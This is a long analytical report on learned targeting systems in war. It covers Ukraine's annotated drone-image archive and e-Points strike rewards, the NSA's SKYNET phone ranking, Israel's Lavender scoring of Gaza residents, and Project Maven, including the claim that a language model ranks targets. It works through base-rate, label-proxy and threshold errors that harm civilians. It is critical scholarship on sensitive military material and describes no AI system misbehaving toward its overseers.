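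The program's stated confidence implied an error rate of about 10%, but it was wrong about 75% of the time. An analyst who reviewed only low-confidence results would not have seen most of these errors. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The evidence is weak, however. It consists of a general's remarks, which do not include the number of images or a definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell which change reduced accuracy. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test on a second set of sensor data. The test involved one experimental program five years ago and does not show how accurate current systems are.

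### What Ukraine's archive holds

Ukraine has a much larger and more varied collection of images. Its battlefield-management software, Delta, combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from troops in one shared picture. Delta's developers also built Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the platform holds about five million annotated images of tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones, most of them from Delta.

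Annotating an image usually means marking where an object is and naming it from a fixed list. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, the group that first developed Delta, told CEPA, a policy institute, that everything in the collection is "carefully tagged and classified". A company that wants to intercept Shahed attack drones can therefore train on thousands of Shaheds from different angles and leave out the tanks and trenches. Neither CEPA nor Averre explains who annotates the images, how annotators settle doubtful cases, or how many images show civilians.

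On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train their own models on this material. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) quotes him as offering "millions of annotated images collected during tens of thousands of combat flights". Allies work through a platform that protects sensitive data, and Ukraine keeps control of the full database. In return, Ukraine hopes to get better models sooner for its own war. Britain signed an agreement in August and Denmark in November, according to Averre. Ninety-two British companies applied for access and 12 received it.

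This archive should be better training data than MSTAR in two respects. Its images come from tens of thousands of flights, so a model is much less likely to learn to identify a type of vehicle by a particular patch of grass. The archive also keeps growing, which helps because Russian crews modify their equipment. CEPA notes that a model trained on older pictures may fail to recognise a tank under a cage or improvised armour.

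A recogniser trained on varied footage could still learn other shortcuts. A pilot steers an attack drone at its target, so in strike footage the target will tend to sit near the middle of the picture and grow larger. The recogniser could learn to favour whatever is in the middle. This is only a hypothesis, but engineers could check it by blacking out the targets and retraining, as Shaya did with radar images.

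### What the footage leaves out

An image reaches the archive only after a series of human choices. A commander sends a drone to a certain area, the crew notices something and decides to follow it, and, if the camera survives long enough to film it, someone uploads the video. Strike footage also requires a decision to attack.

These choices leave out a good deal. A crew may have nothing to upload if it recognises a farmer and flies on, or if it can't tell what a person is carrying and holds back. Crews also film mainly near the front, where The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) puts the depth of the "kill zone" at 20 kilometres. There are presumably far fewer civilians there than in a town behind the lines. Delta also takes in satellite images and other video, so the archive is not all strike footage, but none of the published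 accounts gives the proportion.

A shortage of civilians in the training data makes a recogniser more likely to classify people as combatants, even if every label is correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in an image is a combatant equal the prior odds multiplied by how much more common the person's appearance is among combatants than among civilians. A recogniser learns the prior odds from its training data. In a hypothetical archive where 98 of every 100 people are combatants, those odds are 49 to 1. If a person's appearance is five times as common among civilians as among combatants, the odds fall only to 9.8 to 1, and the recogniser gives a 91% probability that the person is a combatant.

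If the army uses the recogniser in a village where one person in five is a combatant, the correct starting odds are 1 to 4. Dividing by 5 gives odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%. The recogniser's estimate is 86 percentage points too high, even though it weighs the evidence in the picture correctly.

Engineers can correct for a change in the share of combatants from one place to another if they can estimate the new share, but in a war that estimate may be poor. The correction doesn't help with people or situations missing from the training archive. If the archive has no pictures of beekeepers, for example, the recogniser has no examples from which to learn that a figure in a hood and heavy gloves is harmless.

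People are also harder to label than tanks, because a person's legal status often isn't visible from above. If annotators mark a man as "infantry" because a crew attacked him as infantry, the label records the crew's decision. It is then a label proxy, and the model will learn the crews' mistakes along with their skill. None of the accounts of the archive shows that annotators work this way, but they could easily start to when the strike video is the only evidence about the man.

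Much can depend on how a surrendering soldier is labelled. The law of war forbids attacks on a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes a video that a National Guard unit, the Spartan Brigade, submitted as proof of a kill. A Russian soldier notices the drone when it has nearly reached him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. A second video shows his body. The newspaper could not verify the footage.

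Raised hands can mean surrender or panic, and the soldier was running, so the video alone isn't enough to tell whether the attack was lawful. An annotator who labels him "infantry" would not record that ambiguity. With enough examples like this, a recogniser would learn to put a person with raised hands in the same category as a person holding a rifle. To learn the difference, it would need footage of surrenders labelled separately.

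### How the points scheme works

Through a scheme called e-Points, Ukraine also rewards units for results that they can prove on video, such as strikes. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online catalogue, Brave1 Market. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos, which analysts in Kyiv check. Mölling explains in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* that soldiers receive no personal prize money and that regular supplies continue. About 95% of the units that operate drones had joined by April 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026).

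The Washington Post reported in May 2026 that the full list of current values is secret. Officials and soldiers have disclosed some of them over time. The figures below come from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (July 2025) and DT Next's *Gamifying the war* (autumn 2025). РБК-Україна reported the most recent change on 4 December 2026 in *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів"*.

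| Result | Points | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | July 2025 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | July 2025 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | July 2025 |
| Soldier killed | 6, up from 2 | July 2025 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | Autumn 2025 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | Autumn 2025 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | Autumn 2025 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | Autumn 2025 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | Autumn 2025 |
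| Jet-powered Shahed-type drone hit by light air defences | Five times the value of a piston-engined one | December 2026 |

Some later reports repeat old point values. In the summer of 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* still listed six points for a dead soldier. It also reports that units can earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating the wounded.

The table acts as a proxy objective for the units, and officials adjust it as the war changes. A prisoner is worth ten times as many points as a dead soldier, which gives crews a reason to accept a surrender. But none of these reports lists any points for calling off an attack because a civilian was nearby. A crew that does so has used time and battery and has no strike to show the analysts.

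The point values can change which target is the better use of a drone. Suppose that a drone has a 10% chance of destroying a tank and a 40% chance of killing an infantryman. These chances are invented, but the point values are the ones Ukraine has published. Attacking the tank earns 4 points on average. Attacking the infantryman earns an average of 0.8 points when a kill is worth 2, 2.4 when it is worth 6, and 4.8 when it is worth 12. A unit that chose targets only by points would therefore have switched from tanks to infantry when the value of a kill rose from 6 to 12.

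### Whether points have changed what crews strike

Officials say that points change behaviour, and some soldiers agree. According to Euromaidan Press, Fedorov told Politico that raising the reward for infantry from two points to six had doubled the number killed within a month. Business Insider asked Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian regiment, whether the scheme made soldiers go after different targets, and he answered "absolutely" (*Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets*, 2026). Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told the same outlet that units once concentrated on what was in front of them and now had a reason to pursue harder targets, such as trucks more than 100 kilometres from the front.

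These accounts make it very plausible that points influence the choice of target, but they don't show by how much. Fedorov runs the scheme and has an interest in its success. The battlefield was also changing, so crews would have struck more infantry and fewer tanks in any case. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that the reward was raised because Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was relying on small groups of infantry.

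There is also some evidence of specification gaming by people. A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim one another's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn points. This is one soldier's complaint, and others the BBC contacted liked the scheme. A second strike on a damaged tank can be useful because it can stop the enemy from recovering and repairing it. But if the tank was already beyond recovery, the unit has used a drone to earn points without weakening the Russian army.

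Mölling warns that fewer points do not mean less need. A unit may earn few points because its sector is quiet or its work is hard to film, and still be short of drones.

### From points to a trained model

The points can affect a recogniser only if units strike different targets because of them, the units' videos enter the archive, engineers train the recogniser on those videos, and the training changes how it behaves.

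Testimony from officials and soldiers supports the first step, while the second and third rest on official statements. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the scheme builds a set of verified combat data in Delta that helps train AI models. Averre confirms that most of the images in Avengers Labs came from Delta. None of these sources establishes the last step. Nobody has published a comparison of models trained before and after a change in the points, so the idea that the points table affects what recognisers learn is an inference.

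If the effect exists, it would probably make recognisers better at finding whatever earns points, because they would have more examples of it. That would include individual soldiers, for whom Ukraine doubled the reward in autumn 2025. Finding soldiers is riskier for civilians than finding tanks, because a soldier in a muddy jacket looks far more like a villager than a tank looks like a car. A recogniser trained on many examples of soldiers and very few of villagers would be prone to the error in the village example.

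There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Developers can choose how many images of each category to use, which would offset much of any shift in the archive. Soldiers also do not dominate the strikes. Averre gives the ministry's totals for 2026 as more than two million hits and more than 320,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, or roughly one casualty for every six hits. The scheme now covers new tasks as well, and the points for jet-powered drones should bring in footage of targets with no people aboard.

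Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. If engineers kept adding strike videos to the archive at the rate they arrived, recent footage would soon outweigh older material, and the archive would reflect the priorities of the past few months more than those of the whole war. This would help a recogniser keep up with new Russian equipment, but could make it worse at identifying targets that have become rare, such as the tanks that The Kyiv Independent says Russia has largely stopped using in assaults.

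### What fielded recognisers do

Ukraine already uses recognition software on a large scale. The Avengers system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to Averre. CEPA reports the ministry's claim that automatic detection in Delta helps target more than 2,000 Russian assets a day. Both figures measure activity and don't show how many detections were correct, how many real targets the software missed, or how often it marked a civilian vehicle as a military one.

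In these uses the software finds objects and people decide what to do about them. Drone makers describe the same division for the strike itself. A representative of Aero Center, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Military Times that a strike always takes place on the operator's command, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet said it leaves the final decision to a person. These manufacturers' statements about their own products don't establish how long an operator looks at the picture or how often operators reject what the software has marked.

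An operator can catch a recogniser's mistake only if they can see it. A family car inside a box marked "vehicle" may be obvious on a clear screen at low altitude, but much less obvious through a jammed video link in the last seconds of a dive. The Patriot crew in 2003 also had the final decision, and they fired at a symbol displayed by the software.

None of these accounts attributes a civilian death or injury in Ukraine to a recogniser that had learned the wrong thing. They cover data, equipment and incentives, and none investigated civilian harm, so the lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. To establish such a case, an investigator would need the image the software received, the label and confidence it gave, and a record of what the operator saw and did. The investigator would also have to show that the same error recurred in similar scenes, because a single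 wrong label could equally be random error.

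## SKYNET and Lavender, which scored people as suspected militants

Some learned systems are used to find members of a hidden group, such as an armed organisation. Photographs rarely show who belongs to one, so these systems rely on other data, mainly mobile phone records. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), ranked about 55 million phones in Pakistan by how closely their use matched that of a few known al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender, according to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Leaked slides explain how SKYNET worked but mention no attack. The officers describe attacks on people whom Lavender had marked, but say much less about how it calculated the scores.

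### Learning from a few known members

An agency training such a system has a short list of people it believes to be members and a very long list of people it knows little about. One method for such data is positive-unlabelled learning, which Human Rights Watch (2024) describes in an analysis of Israeli military software. The software turns each person's records into features, which are numbers such as calls per day or places visited in a week. Training adjusts the model until it gives high scores to the people on the short list and low scores to most of the others. The system then scores the whole population, and someone sets the score at which a person becomes a suspect.

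Human Rights Watch considers the results largely guesswork. Their accuracy depends partly on how the agency found the members it already knows. Let p(x) be the chance that a person with features x is a member, and c the share of all members whom the agency knows. If it found them at random, the chance that a person with features x is on its list is c × p(x). Since c is the same for everyone, ranking people by how closely they resemble known members also ranks them by how likely they are to be members.

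An agency's list of known members is only a label proxy for membership, because agencies find members through informers, arrests and intercepted calls, which expose some kinds of member more readily than others. In a hypothetical population, 2% of the people who phone a lot are members and the agency knows half of them, so 1% of this group is on its list. Among people who seldom phone, 4% are members, but the agency knows only a tenth of them, so 0.4% of this group is on the list. A system trained on the list will rank the heavy phone users higher, although they are half as likely to be members.

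The agency also has no confirmed list of non-members, so to measure false alarms, its engineers have to assume that people picked at random are innocent.

### How SKYNET ranked 55 million phones

*SKYNET* (2015) is a set of NSA slides from June 2012, leaked by the whistleblower Edward Snowden. The agency's analysts started with seven phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They hoped to find other couriers from metadata, the records of when, where and with whom a phone connects, without the content of the calls. They looked for strangers who used their phones in similar ways, rather than tracing calls outward from the known couriers.

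SKYNET calculated 80 features for each phone. The couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than ordinary phones because couriers travelled more. According to Grothoff and Porup's Ars Technica analysis, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), the software also identified people who travelled together, stayed overnight with friends or moved away permanently.

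To test a detector, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers' phones and checked how high it scored the seventh, leaving out each phone in turn. A random sample of 100,000 phones represented innocent people. The analysts set the threshold so that the detector missed half of the couriers, then counted how many of the random phones scored above it.

Their early detector averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by its closeness to that average. A later one was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each of which classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no tests on its data. The last column below gives the number of phones that the NSA had already selected for surveillance.

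| Detector | False alarms when it misses half the couriers | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

The extra phones behind the last row had much weaker labels. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report because it belongs to a courier's cousin. Choosing phones by their travel also makes the labels depend on the behaviour the detector looks for. The slides do not show whether the detector had to find any of the added phones, or whether the analysts excluded them when counting the phones already under surveillance.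 If the analysts included them in that count, part of the improvement is circular. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

The test was also tiny. Half of seven couriers is three or four phones, and 0.008% of 100,000 is eight. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who studies human rights abuses, doubted that a random forest could learn a good model of terrorists from so few examples, TechRaptor reports. ZME Science also quotes him warning that the model would miss any terrorists who differed statistically from those used to train it.

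### Why a tiny error rate could fill the list with innocent people

SKYNET's lowest false-alarm rate, 0.008%, would still have produced about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million phones. At 0.18% there would have been 99,000. The share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers depends on the base rate, which is how common couriers are in the population. If N phones belong to couriers, the detector finds half of them, and f is the false-alarm rate, that share is

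0.5N / [0.5N + f(55,000,000 − N)]

The slides give no figure for N, so the numbers of couriers below are invented.

| Couriers' phones in Pakistan (invented) | Share of flagged phones that are couriers', at 0.18% | The same share at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even at the lower rate, a flagged phone would have been more likely than not to belong to an al-Qaeda courier only if the group had more than about 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

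This does not mean that the NSA suspected thousands of innocent people, because its analysts used a much stricter cut, the 500 highest-scoring phones. Of these, 21 were already under surveillance, which the analysts took as a sign that they were "on the right track". A random ordering would be expected to put fewer than one such phone in the top 500, so the ranking did better than chance. But surveillance does not confirm that a phone belonged to a courier, and the slides do not give the status of the other 479.

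One slide names Ahmad Zaidan as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The Intercept (2015) identifies him as Al Jazeera's longtime Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Grothoff and Porup call him the highest-rated target of all, which is a broader claim than the slide makes. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda and the Taliban can easily travel like one of their couriers, so a detector built to find similar behaviour would rank him high even if it worked perfectly. The slide also notes that he works for Al Jazeera and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda without giving grounds. If an analyst had checked the score against that listing, one unsupported judgement would have seemed to confirm another.

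No source shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike. Grothoff and Porup suggest it may have, and the abstract of their article cites a 2014 remark by a former director of the NSA and the CIA that "we kill people based on metadata". The remark does not establish which program supplied the metadata. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* puts the number of people killed by drone strikes since 2004 at 2,500 to 4,000, but that figure covers the whole drone campaign. A second leaked presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, lists "analytic triage" as a stage, which suggests that people sorted the results before anyone acted on them.

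### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The main source on Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its widespread use about two weeks into the war.

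Lavender's features are secret. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender, describes a similar "target machine". Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used changes of phone or address, the war would have made them less reliable. One officer told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Families who flee bombing also change address. This would be a clear case of distribution shift, but nobody has published evidence of how much weight Lavender gave to such features or whether engineers adjusted it.

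Lavender's targets made up a far larger share of the population than SKYNET's. *‘The machine did it coldly’* (The Guardian, 2024) reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's armed wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people, more than 1% of Gaza's population. If Lavender was wrong about a tenth of the 37,000 people on its list, it made 3,700 errors, a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% across the population. SKYNET's rate was similar, at 0.18%, but more than 99% of the phones it flagged would be false alarms if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, because couriers would be so much rarer there than militants were in Gaza.

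However, the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, which exceeds even the higher estimate of Hamas's fighters. Islamic Jihad's members may account for the difference, or the estimate may have been too low. The 90% figure also came from a sample, and the list may have been less accurate when it was longest. "Affiliated with Hamas" may also have included many people outside its armed wing.

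### The military's description of a database

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claim. It told The Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. In June 2024 the IDF published a longer explanation, in which it also denied that its data tools select targets autonomously, according to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026).

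The two accounts are partly compatible. A database can store scores from a learned model, and the officers also said a person approved each target. They disagree with the military about how carefully that person checked the target. Directives set out what analysts were supposed to do, which may differ from what they did in the first weeks of a war.

The military's denial that it uses AI to identify operatives is harder to accept. In a February 2023 presentation, Unit 8200's head of data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. UPI (2024) also questioned the military's distinction between a database of suspected members and a list of potential targets, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

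The officers' account also has weaknesses. All six are anonymous, and the Guardian's article adds little independent confirmation because it relied on the same interviews, conducted by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Sophia Goodfriend provided better support in the London Review of Books, where she wrote that her own sources had confirmed the wide use of Lavender and two related systems. One is the Gospel, or Habsora, which proposes buildings as targets. The other is Where's Daddy?, which sends an alert when a marked person enters a family home. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. This makes it very likely that the systems exist and were widely used, but the claims about 37,000 marked people, a 10% error rate and the speed of review still rest mainly on the testimony of a few officers.

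### A label that covered more than fighters

The label can be judged by the IDF's own statement that lawful targets are members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that its training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Hamas governed Gaza, so a rescue worker could be on its payroll without being a fighter.

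If this is true, a check against the label would understate the number of wrong targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system flags 1,000 people and 900 of them match the label "operative". The measured error is 10%. But if a tenth of those 900 are not fighters, another 90 are wrong, and the true error is 190 in 1,000, or 19%. In general, the true error is e + (1 − e)m, where e is the error measured against the label and m is the share of label matches who are not fighters.

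Better engineering could stop the system from flagging the 100 people who don't match the label, but not the 90 who match it without being fighters. Even if the system matched the label perfectly, 100 of every 1,000 people it flagged would be non-fighters.

The share of rescue workers could also be higher on the target list than in the training data, because fighters have reason to hide their calls and rescue workers need their phones to do their job. In another invented example, 9,000 fighters and 1,000 rescue workers fit the label. The system finds half of the fighters and 90% of the rescue workers, so 900 of the 5,400 "operatives" it correctly identifies, or one in six, are rescue workers. With the same 10% error against the label, 25% of the people on the list are not fighters. The source also said that training on civil defence workers' communication patterns would make Lavender more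 likely to select other civilians with similar patterns.

This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how many civil defence workers the data included. A second officer partly supported it, recalling that Lavender began to flag civil defence workers and police officers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. It is also unclear which standard the staff used when they checked several hundred people. +972 Magazine first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing. The 10% may be a fair estimate of the error in that sample if the staff checked for membership of the military wing, but the true error was probably higher if they checked for any affiliation with Hamas.

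A person's name in a database cannot establish their legal status, because membership in an armed group does not by itself determine that status. Andersin (2025), in *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting*, classes Lavender as a decision-support system. A shorter version, the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, argues that such systems can identify a person but cannot judge their legal status.

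The Gospel raises a similar problem for buildings. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch summarises, its categories include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. A system could identify every power target correctly and still propose buildings that the rule of distinction protects.

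### Lowering the threshold to meet demand

Officers could lengthen Lavender's list by widening the definition of an operative or by lowering the score at which a person became a target. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. described both, and said that on days without enough high-scoring targets "we attacked at a lower threshold".

Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, who are more likely to be wrongly flagged than those already on the list. The figures below are invented.

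| People on the list | Fighters among the latest 1,000 | Error among the latest 1,000 | Error on the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 950 | 5% | 5% |
| Top 2,000 | 700 | 30% | 17.5% |
| Top 3,000 | 400 | 60% | 32% |

An officer who knew only that a check had found 95% accuracy among the top 1,000 names would badly misjudge the chance that the next person added was a fighter. He could not necessarily correct this from the person's score, because a rating of 80 out of 100 need not mean an 80% chance of being a fighter. A check therefore applies only to the threshold and definition used when staff carried it out. Nothing in the officers' account suggests that the army repeated the check each time it lowered the threshold.

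The demand for targets came from decisions people made before any scoring. In earlier wars, the only operatives the army attacked in their homes were senior ones, and officers spent a long time assembling evidence on each. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. The old procedure was too slow for tens of thousands of people. B. recalled constant pressure to "bring us more targets". Another officer said he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

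The Israeli military had already praised its systems for their output. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief, said that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 operation "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". GreatReporter cautions that these are the rates at which targets were produced, not approved or struck. The figures also don't measure how many of the 100 targets were correct.

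A later +972 investigation traces the pressure to the top of the government. According to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, the military chief Herzi Halevi told the cabinet 48 hours into the war that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu is said to have told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had. TRT Haber belongs to Turkey's state broadcaster, which is openly hostile to Israel, so its wording should be treated with caution. If the exchange took place, the demand for strikes at that point did not come from a flaw in any model.

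Some output figures have been attributed to the wrong system. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak, a lawyer and a computer scientist who have published a paper on Lavender, discuss a figure of 850,000 targets detected by the end of 2025. That figure comes from a presentation by the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems about a different program, Tzayad, and covers people, vehicles and other objects on all fronts. According to *850,000 Marked*, a report by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, Elbit later said that the figure reflected processed data and not actual enemy targets.

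### What twenty seconds of review could catch

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake, because the armed groups' military wings had no women. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

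This check could remove women whom Lavender had marked in error. It could not catch a male rescue worker, or a man whose low score qualified only because the threshold had dropped overnight. It would also miss what B. called the most common mistake, which was when an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Lavender could have scored the phone's past use correctly, and the bomb could still have hit the wrong person, because the phone was no longer a reliable proxy for its owner.

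Some officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that war left no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept some errors. A tired or vengeful analyst can do worse than a model, but the army could also have attacked fewer junior operatives and examined each one for longer.

Senior officers also debated whether the recommendations of AI tools received enough scrutiny, according to a Washington Post investigation reported by The Jerusalem Post. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

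Poor records could have hidden the errors. According to TRT Haber's summary, the later +972 investigation alleges that when a strike killed someone the algorithm had marked, the army recorded that person as a "terrorist". A count based on those records would show no mistaken targets, even if there were many. If engineers trained the model on the same records, it would learn from its own errors as if they were correct identifications, though none of the published accounts shows that they did.

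### The permitted number of civilian deaths

People, not Lavender, decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, without weighing individual cases, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The IDF denies this and says it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. The officers also said the army preferred to attack junior operatives at home, where they were easier to find, and used unguided bombs to save more expensive ones.

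To see how much each choice matters, suppose an army marks 100 men and attacks each at home. Each man is with ten civilians, about the number one officer used in his illustration, and everyone in the house dies. As in the earlier example, ten of the men do not match the label and another nine match it but are not fighters. The remaining figures are invented.

| What the army changes | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
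|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,019 |
| Removes the nine non-fighters from the label | 91 | 920 |
| Raises the threshold, which drops 40 men, 15 of them non-fighters | 60 | 604 |
| Identifies every fighter perfectly | 81 | 810 |
| Permits at most five civilian deaths per strike | 0 | 0 |

In this example, perfect identification prevents only about a fifth of the civilian deaths. The other 810 civilians die beside men who really are fighters, because the army allows itself to kill ten people to reach one. The last row matches B.'s account that when the limit temporarily fell to five, officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home.

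In the interview with Woodcock, Rehak treats the limit as part of Lavender and calculates that the system was configured to cause at least 1,500 deaths for every 100 targets. The officers, however, described a maximum that the army set, and a strike on a man who was alone would have fallen far below it. In their accounts, the limit also applied at a later stage than the scoring. The distinction affects the remedy, because an army could retrain Lavender without changing the limit, or lower the limit without changing the software.

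The number of people who died because of Lavender's scores is unknown. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war belonged to 1,340 families. That fits the officers' description of strikes on homes, but the figures don't identify which homes the army found through Lavender. The officers disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Yet the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that the tracking systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later. If the first officer is right, most of those 37,000 people may never have become strike targets.

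## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and Iran

Project Maven is the US military's best-known programme for finding targets with learned software. Journalists have linked it to civilian deaths in Somalia, Syria, Iraq and Iran, but none has shown that one of its models misidentified a person or building that American forces then struck. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that Maven is safe, because the military rarely discloses which strikes used it and doesn't usually examine the software when it investigates a civilian death.

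### What Maven recognises

The name Project Maven covers two things that news reports often confuse. One is a group of recognisers trained on images and video from drones and other sensors to identify people, vehicles and buildings. The other is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in a single display. According to Military Times, the platform also recommends weapons and uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Someone who says that Maven picked a target could therefore mean a recogniser, a language model or an entry that an analyst typed into a database.

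Google was the Pentagon's first partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Much of what the public knows about those years comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, cites her reporting that the military introduced the recognisers in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the models should have worked better there than in unfamiliar terrain. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

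Maven's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. It fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026). The earliest models were less accurate, scoring below 30% in new terrain and at times below 10%, according to Manson's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Neither figure is specific to Somalia.

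These percentages are a poor measure of the danger to civilians, because they don't separate military vehicles that Maven missed from family cars that it marked as military. They also compare the software with analysts, although in practice analysts use the software. An analyst who checks every mark might score above 84%, while a hurried one who accepts most of them might fall towards 60%.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

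American forces have fought al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, in Somalia since 2007, mainly from the air. In the Intercept article *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny, a news site, relays the counts. The deaths are minimums, and the deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from the other figures.

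| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
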